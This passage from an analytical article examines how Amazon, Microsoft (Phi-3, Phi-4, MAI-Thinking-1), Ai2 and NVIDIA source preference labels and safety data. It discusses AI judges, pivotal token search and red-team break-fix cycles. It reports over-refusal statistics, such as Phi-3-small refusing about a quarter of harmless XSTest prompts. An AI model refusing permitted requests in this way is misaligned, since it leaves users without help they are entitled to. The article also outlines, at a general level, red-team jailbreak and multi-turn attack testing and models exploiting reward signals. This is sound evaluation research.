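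Unlike the technical reports, the card describes human evaluation of text. Several people assess each response to a set of challenging prompts on factors such as quality, verbosity and formatting. These assessments resemble Apple's single-response grades, but AWS presents them as a way to track development and doesn't say that any were used as training labels.

In the Amazon Science article *Building trust into AI*, the scientists Charith Peris and Yao Ma describe RLHF as using "feedback from or preference comparison with humans", so some labels may not be comparisons. AWS's *generative ai development disclosure*, a general statement about training data, says curation "may include" human and automated annotation and preference ranking, so AI judges may have supplied some of the labels.

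More detail about Nova now seems unlikely. In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon was withdrawing Premier, Omni, Canvas and Reel to concentrate on a single frontier model. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, a model for software engineering and multi-step office tasks. The announcement concentrates on benchmark scores, speed and cost. Ergo's weights are openly available, so outsiders can test its behaviour without using Amazon's service, but they would also need the weights from before any preference training to measure its effect.

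## Microsoft's Phi-3: repeated rounds of safety testing and retraining

Amazon mentions only briefly that its red team's findings guided later training, but Microsoft has published a whole paper on that process. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle in which Microsoft repeatedly tested candidate models, built training data around the faults it found, and retrained. Microsoft used this cycle on Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Phi-3-small (7 billion) and Phi-3-medium (14 billion). The paper cites two public preference datasets, so readers can look up who labelled the responses and how. But Microsoft had GPT-4 rewrite some of the responses, and the original labels may not apply to the rewritten versions.

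### The five stages

Each round of the cycle goes like this:

1. The model team assembles safety data. It adapts public datasets and adds examples that address the red team's latest findings.
2. It trains the model by SFT and then DPO, mixing the safety data with its other training data both times.
3. It runs tests of safety and general quality on the results and picks release candidates.
4. Microsoft's AI Red Team tries to make the candidates produce harmful content.
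5. Microsoft uses the test scores and the red team's findings to identify the remaining weaknesses, which determine the data for the next round.

The red team worked independently of the people who trained the models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the team's work, explains that the team is responsible only for finding risks, while product teams have to fix them. The Office of Responsible AI also contributed to the Phi-3 paper.

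Microsoft repeated the second and third stages several times before it sent a model to the red team. It trained multiple candidates on different data mixtures and shortlisted them by test results, so the red team didn't have to spend time on weak ones. The results of these trials would show how much each dataset contributed, but Microsoft doesn't publish them. It also doesn't explain how it chose between a safer candidate and a more capable one.

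According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the red team examined Phi-3-mini repeatedly. Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium then went through the same process with identical datasets and slightly more samples.

### The public preference data

The older of the two cited datasets comes from Anthropic. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose between two responses at each turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful and honest response, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers labelled a sample of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

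To train a harmless model on the second kind of comparison, a developer treats the response that the worker didn't pick as the better one. This teaches the model what to avoid, but the "better" response may still be poor. Bai and colleagues found that a model could probably score very well on provocative prompts by replying with something like "I can't answer that". Many of their early models also recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. They advised other developers to have workers choose the best response instead.

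The second dataset, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), comes from Peking University. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The helpfulness ranking ignores harm, so a detailed answer to a question about committing a crime ranks above a refusal. A developer therefore has to decide which ranking to train on for which prompts, and Microsoft doesn't explain what it decided.

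The *BeaverTails* guidelines partly address the problem Anthropic ran into. A flat refusal counts as safe, but a response that adds advice, facts or legal grounds ranks higher. However, all the responses came from Alpaca-7B, an early open model with weak safety training. Annotators marked about 55% of the question-and-answer pairs in the larger release as unsafe, so good examples of constructive refusals were probably scarce.

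Because these datasets are public, much more is known about their annotators than about Apple's or Amazon's:

| | Anthropic's data | BeaverTails | Microsoft's in-house data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | About 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness | 361,903 for each quality in the larger release | Not disclosed |
| Source of responses | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | Alpaca-7B | Not disclosed |
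| Annotators | Crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork | 70 full-time workers, through a contractor | Not disclosed |
| Agreement | About 63%, between workers and researchers | 62% for helpfulness and 61% for harmlessness, between workers | Not disclosed |

Ji and colleagues estimate their annotators' pay at about $7 to $9 an hour, compared with a minimum wage of $3.55 in Beijing. Annotators had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test before starting work. They agreed on 82% of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but on only 61% of comparisons when ranking two responses by harmlessness. If all pairs were equally contested, 61% agreement would mean that a perfect reward model could match an individual annotator only about 73% of the time. Apple's graders disagreed less often, though Apple didn't choose its prompts to provoke harm.

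The two datasets are also less independent than they look. *BeaverTails* took many of its prompts from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another Anthropic project, in which people tried to make a model behave badly and picked the more harmful of two responses at each turn. Much of the public data behind Phi-3's safety training may therefore come from what people recruited by Anthropic thought to ask around 2022. Examples of newer kinds of misuse had to come from Microsoft's own data.

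### What GPT-4's rewriting leaves of the human labels

Microsoft changed the public data in several ways to improve its quality, including having GPT-4 write new responses and applying a method from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-team data and had GPT-3.5 turn each one into an instruction and write a safe response. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. The rewording matters because models trained only on harmful questions complied more often with harmful instructions.

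Suppose a tenant asks how to get into the landlord's office at night and take back the deposit. Response A is "I can't answer that", and Response B helps with the plan. An annotator marks B as more harmful. GPT-4 then replaces A with a response that declines to help with a break-in but explains how to claim the deposit in court.

The new A is probably better than the old one, and it gives the model a good example to follow. But no annotator has compared it with B. The new pair rests on the assumption that GPT-4's response is preferable, which is safe enough here but less so when the original responses were both acceptable. How much of the annotator's judgment remains depends on what GPT-4 replaced:

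| GPT-4 replaces | What remains of the annotator's judgment |
|---|---|
| The preferred response | B was the worse of the original two |
| The rejected response | A was the better of the original two |
| Both responses | Nothing about the responses, though a person may have written the prompt |

Microsoft doesn't say which of these it did, or for how much of the data. It also doesn't mention anyone checking the new responses, though Bianchi and colleagues checked theirs.

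GPT-4's responses bring in OpenAI's preferences, just as Gemini's outputs bring Google's into Apple's 2026 models. OpenAI's preferences don't always match the *BeaverTails* guidelines. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that when GPT-4 wrongly refused a harmless question, it nearly always gave one curt sentence, without an explanation or an alternative.

The in-house data addressed specific risks that the red team had reported. Microsoft used these datasets for SFT or DPO, depending on which worked better. Microsoft doesn't disclose whether people or models wrote the responses, or who decided which response in a pair was better.

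### The red team's part

The red team simulated a "low-skilled" adversary, who asks directly for harmful content, and an "intermediate" one, who tries to get around the model's safeguards. It used both approaches in single prompts and in multi-turn conversations. The topics included hate speech, bias, violence, sexual content, cybersecurity and current events. They came from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and didn't necessarily match the categories in the training data, so the red team could find problems that the public datasets had missed.

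Microsoft's open-source software PyRIT automated much of the testing. It can generate prompts, score responses and have a language model play the user. The red team checked the scores by hand and corrected mistakes, so people made the final decision on whether a response was harmful. They graded each response on its own rather than choosing which of several they preferred.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AI judges work well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the red team has relied on experts. They also write that red team members need to be able to step back from disturbing material and get mental health support.

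The testers also considered questions that benchmarks don't cover, such as whether a conversation might make users uncomfortable or whether users were likely to trust the model. Their answers helped Microsoft decide what to work on next. Deciding which failures needed correcting may have been the most important human contribution to Phi-3's safety data, because people did this even if GPT-4 wrote every response in the in-house datasets.

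### The 75% reduction

After several rounds, the Phi-3 models produced on average 75% less harmful content on a set of prompts the red team had used. This reduction is relative, so a fall from 40% of responses to 10% would count the same as a fall from 4% to 1%. Microsoft notes that the underlying percentages are higher than they would be in ordinary use because the red team wrote its prompts to provoke harm.

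The result is reasonable evidence that safety training as a whole worked. But Microsoft also claims that repetition was necessary, and that the cycle dealt with many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can. The 75% figure doesn't support this claim, because it compares the finished models with versions that had no safety training. Two invented histories show the problem:

| | No safety training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
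|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the gain comes early | 40% harmful | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| Every round helps equally | 40% harmful | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Both histories end with a 75% reduction, but in the first the later rounds hardly matter. Microsoft doesn't give the number of rounds, the results of each round or the size of any dataset, so outsiders can't tell which history is closer to the truth. The first is at least plausible, because Bianchi and colleagues made their models substantially less harmful in a single round of fine-tuning, using only 500 to 1,000 safety examples.

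Microsoft could have tested the cycle by training a fresh copy of the model once on all the data it had accumulated by the end. If that copy turned out equally safe, the cycle would still have been useful for finding the right data, but retraining in rounds would have added nothing. In a related experiment, Bai and colleagues trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons of their earliest models' responses and another on the same number, two-thirds of which came from improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model, so newer comparisons can help even when the amount of data stays the same, though the experiment covered only helpfulness.

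The choice of test prompts probably also makes the improvement look larger than it is. Microsoft used the red team's findings to shape the data for each fix, then measured the improvement on prompts from the same team. Even if no prompt appeared in both training and testing, the model had been trained on the kinds of failure in the test. Prompts held back from the start, or written afterwards by a different team, would have been a fairer test.

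Microsoft also ran public benchmarks, but used them to compare candidates during development. Chance often raises the best candidate's score a little, so these scores are probably slightly too high as well.

Phi-3.5-Vision, a later model that also accepts images, provides better evidence. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives its safety scores with and without safety training, on scales from 0 to 10. With the training, scores rose from 4.66 to 9.10 on the public test VLGuard, from 3.56 to 5.44 on the public test RTVLM, and from 7.06 to 8.16 on Microsoft's private test. The larger gains on the public tests suggest that the training did more than fix problems Microsoft had found internally, although Microsoft had built the training data around harm categories from both public and internal benchmarks. These scores don't separate the effects of different rounds either.

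In another test, GPT-4 simulated a hostile user over several turns and then graded the model's responses. The Phi-3 models did about as well as their competitors. Phi-3-medium continued a harmful text in 1.0% of cases, compared with 1.3% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, but produced a harmful summary in 11.2%, compared with 8.2%. When asked for protected third-party content, Phi-3-mini failed 24.0% of the time, the same rate as its predecessor Phi-2. The red team also ran its own tests on Llama 3 and two other competitors, but the chart behind the 75% figure shows only Phi-3 models.

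### Refusing harmful and harmless prompts

A model could avoid all harmful content by refusing everything. *XSTest* is designed to catch this. It has 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a program), and 200 harmful questions for contrast, such as how to kill a person. Microsoft reports these refusal rates:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
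|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Phi-3-small refused 35 more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium, but also 35 more harmless ones. Someone building a homework helper for children might accept that trade-off, but it would frustrate a crime novelist.

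But models don't all face the same trade-off. Llama 3 refused 163 harmful prompts and Phi-3-medium 158, a difference that could be chance. Yet Llama 3 refused only 6 harmless prompts, while Phi-3-medium refused 31. Microsoft writes that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which understates the gap. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-4, which rewrote some of Phi-3's training data, refused all but one of the harmful prompts and fully refused only 6.4% of the harmless ones. It thus appears to have had a better balance than any of the Phi-3 models.

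Models may refuse harmless requests because they learn to react to alarming words instead of what the user wants. Too much safety data can cause this. When Bianchi and colleagues added 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones, their model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of *XSTest*. Phi-3 may have had the same problem, but this is a guess without the dataset sizes. The amount of safety data can't fully explain its refusals, because Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium used the same datasets and refused harmless prompts at very different rates.

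The refusal rates need careful reading because Microsoft gives a single rate for each model and doesn't explain how it counted partial refusals, in which a model objects and then answers anyway. Röttger and colleagues distinguish these from full refusals. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%.

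The harmful prompts are also short, direct questions in English, and Röttger and colleagues warn that they aren't a comprehensive test of safety. Phi-3-small's 96.5% is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would resist the red team's intermediate adversary.

### Phi-3.5 in other languages

Microsoft released the Phi-3.5 models in August 2024 with better support for languages other than English, and added multilingual safety tests to the paper. The largest used about 2,800 harmful prompts in each language, with GPT-4 judging whether the model had refused. Phi-3.5-MoE is a larger model that uses only part of its network for each token, and Mistral-Nemo is a competitor with 12 billion parameters:

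| Harmful prompts refused | Phi-3.5-mini | Phi-3.5-MoE | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 69.1% | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| French | 87.4% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| German | 88.1% | 88.0% | 86.5% |
| Japanese | 60.0% | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Spanish | 86.4% | 87.8% | 85.3% |

All three models refused much less often in Chinese and Japanese than in the European languages. Because Mistral-Nemo shows the same pattern, part of the gap may come from the prompts or from GPT-4's judgments. The test contains no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether needless refusals also vary by language.

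In conversations simulated by GPT-4, the rates of harmful continuations differed little between languages. Phi-3.5-mini continued harmful text in 0.7% to 1.6% of cases in seven languages, compared with 0.6% in English. Mistral-Nemo did so in 2.3% to 3.4% of cases.

Microsoft also had the models rate the toxicity of about 1,000 prompts per language, and compared their ratings with human reviewers' ratings. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.16 to 0.21. The larger Phi-3.5-MoE scored 0.25 to 0.38, about the same as Mistral-Nemo. The smaller model would have been a poor substitute for human annotators, at least on these prompts.

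The red team separately tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that safe behaviour carried over "surprisingly well" to the other three languages, even though post-training was only in English. They give no figures, and the refusal rates above suggest that it carried over better to Spanish than to Chinese. They say languages with less training data need further study.

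### Microsoft's caveats and later account

Microsoft warns in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* that no single set of metrics can capture all of a model's risks, and that Phi-3 can still produce stereotypes, false information and offensive content. It advises developers to test the models for their own uses and add safeguards such as filters. It also advises them to do further checks before using the models in decisions about matters like credit, jobs or housing.

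For Phi-3.5, Microsoft adds that safety may be weaker in some languages and that very long conversations can drift. It also says that Phi-3.5-Vision sometimes answers harmful requests, and attributes this partly to useful abilities such as reading text in images.

Microsoft's documentation page *AI Red Team* lists the Phi-3 method as a reference for securing AI systems. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues still recommended break-fix cycles, but as a way to make attacks more expensive, not as a guarantee of safety. They observed that the larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to manipulate. They suggested that continually combining attack and defence may work better than a single round of red teaming, and warned that a fix can create a new risk. Phi-3-small may be an example of such a side effect, since it refused nearly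 all the harmful questions in *XSTest* but also about a quarter of the harmless ones.

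## Microsoft's Phi-4 and later models: preference pairs made by AI judges and answer checks

The *Phi-3 Technical Report* describes the model's preference data in only a few sentences. The DPO data covered chat, reasoning and responsible AI, and Microsoft used outputs it didn't want as the rejected responses. Eight months later, Microsoft explained in much more detail how it made the preference pairs for Phi-4. AI judges and automatic answer checks supplied nearly all the labels. In 2026 another group at Microsoft returned to human comparisons for its reward model, but let AI judges overrule the reward model.

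### Unwanted outputs as rejected responses

A developer can turn an unwanted output into a preference pair without anyone comparing two responses. Suppose Phi-3 tends to finish its answer and then write the user's next question. Microsoft could collect such outputs, pair each with a clean answer and label the clean answer as better. One person can judge this behaviour to be bad and apply that judgment to thousands of pairs.

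Microsoft doesn't explain who decided which outputs were unwanted, where the preferred responses came from or how many pairs there were. For Phi-3.5-Vision, it used mostly text pairs, plus a smaller set with images. It planned to add more pairs about reasoning and hallucinations (made-up facts), and Phi-4's training includes both kinds.

### Pivotal token search

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that went through SFT and then two rounds of DPO. Most first-round pairs came from pivotal token search, a method for finding the few tokens that a correct answer depends on.

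The search needs a question with a known answer. At any point in a response, the researchers can have the model finish it many times and count how often the final answer is right to estimate the chance of success from that point. A pivotal token changes this chance sharply, by at least 0.2 in the report's illustration.

Take an invented question. A landlord keeps 20% of a deposit for cleaning, then 25% of what remains for a broken window, and returns $600. How large was the deposit? (The answer is $1,000.) Phi-4 begins, "To find the share returned, we", and 30% of its attempts from here succeed. It writes "multiply", and the chance rises to 80%, because it will now work out that 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A few lines later it has "the deposit was 600" and writes "times". The chance drops to 15%, since 600 times 0.6 is $360. Each of these tokens yields a pair:

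| Text so far | Chance before | Preferred token | Rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To find the share returned, we" | 0.30 | "multiply" (0.80) | "add" (0.10) |
| "… so the deposit was 600" | 0.80 | "divided" (0.95) | "times" (0.15) |

The chance of a correct answer before a token is the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by how often the model picks that token. If "multiply" and "add" are the only options, Phi-4 must be choosing "multiply" 29% of the time, so making that choice more likely would help a lot.

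In DPO, the question and the text so far serve as the prompt, and each "response" is a single token.

Testing every position would take a lot of computation, so the search first compares the chance of a right answer at the start of a response with the chance at the end, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the difference reaches the threshold, the search splits the response and repeats the comparison on each part, down to single tokens.

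The search can miss pivotal tokens. If "multiply" and "times" fall in the same part, the chance of success across that part goes from 0.30 to 0.15. That change is below the 20-point threshold, so the search moves on without finding either token. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the search is sure to find every pivotal token only if the chance moves more or less steadily in one direction. They write that every token it finds is pivotal, but that depends on good estimates. The illustration used 529 completions per token, for a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With 20 completions, the standard error would be about 10 points, enough to produce some false alarms. The report doesn't give the number of completions used for the training data.

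The researchers kept only questions that the model got right 20% to 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard ones.

If DPO were run on complete solutions instead, the failed solution above would be the rejected response. Training would then lower the probability of "multiply" along with "times", although "multiply" was the best choice in that solution. Abdin and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a correct solution contained a risky token that the model chose only 12% of the time. Using that solution as the preferred response would have strongly reinforced the token because it was so unlikely. They also argue that once two solutions diverge, comparing the probabilities of their later tokens isn't very meaningful.

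Many pivotal tokens aren't mistakes at all. In one of the report's examples, Phi-4 can cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both are valid, but it reaches the right answer more reliably by cross-multiplying. A human annotator couldn't have supplied this label by reading the two options, because it describes Phi-4's own reliability rather than the quality of the text. (Kazemnejad and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to replace PPO's critic.)

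The first round had about 250,000 pairs. Multiple-choice questions supplied 53% of them, mathematics 31% and code 15%. The remaining 1% concerned safety and questions the model couldn't answer.

### The judge-guided round

For the second round, Microsoft made about 850,000 pairs of complete responses. The prompts came from public instruction datasets, with some added for safety. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 wrote the responses, and GPT-4o graded them.

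Abdin and colleagues print the judge's instructions in full. GPT-4o first had to list the faults in each response and decide whether each fault came from misunderstanding, poor logic, a factual error or style. It then had to discuss the differences between the responses and grade each one from 1 to 5 for accuracy, style and detail. It could not penalise a response for being too detailed or too concise unless the question asked for a particular level of detail.

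Microsoft turned these grades into labels in two ways. In about 532,000 pairs, judging by the names of the datasets, the response with the higher accuracy grade won. In another 266,000, the response with the higher average of all three grades won. The two rules can disagree, as invented grades for the tenant's question about scuff marks show:

| | Accuracy | Style | Detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
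| Response A (careful) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Response B (warm, long, wrong) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.3 |

A wins on accuracy and B wins on the average. Accuracy decides two thirds of the pairs, which limits the damage, but the other third could still teach the model that enough charm and detail make up for getting the law wrong. It is unclear whether the same pair could appear under both rules, or how Microsoft handled ties, which must be common on a five-point scale.

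GPT-4o also graded its own responses. If it favours its own writing style, Phi-4 would learn that style, and the report includes no test for this. Microsoft says the purpose of DPO is to align the model with "human preferences", but doesn't mention people checking any of GPT-4o's grades.

Still, Phi-4's preference data is better documented than Apple's or Amazon's. Microsoft disclosed the number of pairs, the models that wrote the responses, the grading scale and the grader's exact instructions. Instructions for an AI grader may be easier to publish than a 170-page manual for contractors.

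### Pairs that teach the model to admit ignorance

Both rounds included pairs designed to discourage guessing. Without them, Phi-4 almost never responded that it didn't know an answer. For example, it would invent a name when asked who was ranked 297th in tennis.

Microsoft ran Phi-4 several times on trivia questions with known answers, and had GPT-4o write a correct answer and a polite refusal for each. Questions that Phi-4 sometimes got right produced pairs with the correct answer preferred to the refusal, and questions it sometimes got wrong produced pairs with the refusal preferred to the wrong answer. The pairs used only the first five tokens of each response, presumably because the opening of a response determines whether it answers or declines.

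Here the human preference is a rule, written once by researchers, that admitting ignorance is better than making something up. The usual benchmark score conflicts with this rule. Abdin and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses every time and gets 6% right. If training changes this to 3% right, 3% wrong and 94% refusals, the score falls by three percentage points, although the model misleads people far less often.

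### What each round added

Microsoft tested the model after SFT, after each DPO round, and after a version of the training that skipped the first round:

| Test | SFT | Pivotal tokens only | AI judge only | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 82.8 | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
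| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 80.8 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| HumanEval+ (code, stricter tests) | 77.9 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
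| ArenaHard (user requests, AI-judged) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| PhiBench (Microsoft's internal test) | 48.2 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 56.2 |

On MATH, the pivotal token round produces the whole gain. On GPQA, the first round adds 6.3 points and the second adds 2.5 more.

The AI judge helped most on ArenaHard, where a GPT-4 model also does the judging, as Abdin and colleagues point out. A model trained on GPT-4o's preferences should score well when a similar model grades its answers, whether or not people would like them more. But this overlap can't explain all of the improvement on ArenaHard, because the pivotal token round alone raised the score by 9.8 points with hardly any judged pairs.

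The judge-guided round lowered the DROP score by about 11 points, with or without the first round. The researchers think the reported score understates the model's ability, which may be right if the model now puts correct numbers inside paragraphs that the scoring software can't parse. They accept the low IFEval score as a real weakness and attribute it to training data that emphasised questions and reasoning. The judge's three criteria didn't include following instructions, which can't have helped, but the IFEval score fell just as far after the pivotal token round.

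Microsoft reports no test in which people compared Phi-4's responses with another model's, or with those of the SFT version.

### What people still did

People wrote many of the questions that the rest of the process depended on. In Microsoft's experiments, questions from human sources were substantially more effective for training than synthetic ones. Microsoft's researchers also wrote the questions in PhiBench, which they used to choose data mixtures and settings. For safety, Microsoft adapted the same Anthropic and BeaverTails comparisons it had used for Phi-3 and added in-house data.

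The AI Red Team tested Phi-4 for two weeks, acting as both average and hostile users. It judged that the model behaved similarly to Phi-3 and found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with further rounds of safety training. Phi-4 resisted jailbreaks, encoded prompts and attacks spread over several turns well. Strings of text that the team generated to break Phi-3-medium's safeguards also didn't work on Phi-4. Microsoft doesn't list the risky behaviours or give results from before and after the fixes, so this account is less detailed than that of Phi-3's break-fix cycle.

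In Microsoft's simulated conversations, Phi-4 failed 7.3% of jailbreak tests, compared with 11.1% for Phi-3-medium, and reproduced protected third-party content about half as often. It did worse on two measures, continuing harmful text in 3.6% of cases instead of 1.0% and scoring 4.6 out of 5 instead of 4.8 for basing its answers on information in the prompt. These comparisons are a little uncertain because Microsoft may have graded the old and new models with different judges. It names GPT-4o as the simulator and grader for Phi-4 and GPT-4 for Phi-3, yet the older models' scores are almost all the same in both reports.

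### Are AI labels good enough?

Cost is a strong argument for AI judges. At Lambert's prices, 850,000 human labels would cost at least $850,000, and the same number of AI labels would cost less than $8,500, although GPT-4o's long written critiques may have cost more than a typical AI label. A developer can also change an AI judge's criteria in an afternoon and relabel everything, whereas collecting new human labels takes weeks.

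Quality is also a reason to use answer checks where answers can be verified. Comparing a response with an answer key avoids the errors human graders can make when they are tired or swayed by a confident tone. Apple, whose graders often disagreed about difficult prompts, also used answer checks for mathematics. Phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o on both GPQA (56.1 against 50.6) and MATH (80.4 against 74.6), so GPT-4o's ability didn't limit Phi-4's. Phi-4's maths ability also seems genuine, since it outscored much larger models on American maths contests held in November 2024, after Microsoft had collected its training data.

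Answer checks can't label replies to a request such as writing a condolence message, where the preference depends on the judge's taste. For Phi-4, that judge was GPT-4o. In their discussion of benchmarks, Abdin and colleagues warn that AI judges sometimes put style and fluency ahead of accuracy and sound reasoning. They gave the PhiBench judge detailed marking notes to counter this, which made scoring much more consistent. The instructions they published for the training judge contain no such notes, so Microsoft apparently took more care over judging PhiBench answers than over judging its training data.

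Phi-4 also sometimes gives long, elaborate answers to simple questions. Microsoft admits these can be tedious and attributes them to the many step-by-step examples in the training data. Human annotators reading the answers might have caught the problem, although people's preference for detail has also led reward models to overrate detailed answers.

### After Phi-4: borrowed reasoning and a return to annotators

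Phi-4-reasoning is a 2025 successor to Phi-4. According to The Decoder, Microsoft fine-tuned it on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini and added reinforcement learning for a "plus" version. This kind of fine-tuning needs no preference labels, but it passes on the tendencies of the model that wrote the examples.

Microsoft AI, a separate group within the company, took a different approach with a much larger model in June 2026. Its *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model trained without distillation from other companies' models, and a reward model trained only on human preference data from several vendors' annotators. Microsoft AI wrote in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* that it used such data because they show directly whether better benchmark scores give users a better experience.

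Annotators scored several responses to the same prompt side by side, from 1 to 5. The reward model is a language model that takes all the responses together as input and predicts their scores as text. Its prediction for the first response is the least noisy, so Microsoft AI runs it once per response, with a different response first each time. The reward is the probability the model assigns to a score of 5.

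If the reward model's probabilities reflect real differences among annotators, that choice makes training favour responses that some people love over ones that nearly everybody likes. The report doesn't discuss this. Suppose the model predicts a 40% chance of a 5 and a 60% chance of a 2 for a joking reply, and a 30% chance of a 5 and a 70% chance of a 4 for a plain one. The plain reply has the higher average score, 4.3 against 3.2, but the joking reply gets the higher reward. Microsoft AI found this reward more stable than the alternatives it tried, but publishes no comparison.

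Human preferences also rank below other signals. When instructions can be checked, the reward model matters only if all the sampled responses follow them equally well. If the tenant wants a letter of under 100 words and only some drafts comply, the drafts are judged on whether they meet the limit. In safety training, a response that an AI judge finds in breach of policy gets the minimum reward, however much annotators might like it.

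Microsoft AI justifies the veto with an audit in which the reward model gave a score of 3 or more to 87.8% of the responses that broke policy according to the compliance check. So a reward model trained on people's choices can miss much of what a written policy forbids. But the check could also be too strict, since the report doesn't describe people reviewing the disputed responses.

The AI judges tended to push responses towards being longer and more ornate, which Microsoft AI countered with the reward model and a penalty for unusual length. For style, grades of 0, 1 or 2 worked better than finer ones because they were harder for the model to exploit. The company also rewrote multiple-choice problems as open questions, since a lucky guess can earn a reward. More than half of Phi-4's pivotal token pairs had come from multiple-choice questions.

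The prompts for style training included conversations with Microsoft's consumer Copilot, filtered for personal information, from users who hadn't opted out of training. Other prompts came from vendors and from Arena, a site where people compare AI models. The report doesn't give the number of comparisons, the annotators' pay or their instructions for the training data, and its description of the AI judges doesn't name the models used. If any of those models came from another company, the rewards could have reintroduced that company's preferences.

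Unlike Phi-4, MAI-Thinking-1 was evaluated by human raters. The raters, managed by the vendor Surge AI, compared it with two of Anthropic's Claude models on 1,276 English tasks. It won 49% of comparisons with Sonnet 4.6 and lost 45%, a lead just outside the margin of error. Against Opus 4.6 it won 43% and lost 52%. Raters preferred its concision and style to those of both models, but found it no more accurate or complete than either. Microsoft AI describes agreement among the raters as strong but gives no figure. Some of the tasks and some of the training prompts came from Copilot logs, which may have given MAI-Thinking-1 a small advantage.

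Seven newer models followed in November, according to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

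## How the three companies' reports compare with open-lab documentation

Microsoft published the instructions for Phi-4's AI judge but not the preference pairs that the judge labelled. Some developers publish both. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, is an open lab, meaning that it releases training data and code as well as models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ai2 turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants, and *Olmo 3* (2025) covers models that Ai2 trained from scratch. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents a large set of human comparisons that NVIDIA has released.

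| | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 271,409 for the 8B model, 334,302 for the 70B model | 200,000 for the reasoning models, 259,922 for the Instruct models | 40,476 |
| Prompts | Public datasets, real conversations with ChatGPT, synthetic prompts | Similar sources | Two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT |
| Responses | A pool of models, including an early Tülu 3 | Mostly a large and a small Qwen3 model | 17 models, including three Phi-3 models |
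| Labels | GPT-4o | Model size, or GPT-4.1 | Three to five people per pair |
| Agreement | Not reported | Not reported | Weighted kappa of 0.89, after filtering |
| Downloads | Pairs, code and models from each stage | Pairs, code and models from each stage | Pairs with annotators' scores and written reasons |

*Olmo 3* remains Ai2's most recent report on preference data. Olmo Hybrid, a 2026 model, uses the same post-training datasets as Olmo 3, according to Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B*. The five models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) are base models.

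### Ai2's preference pairs

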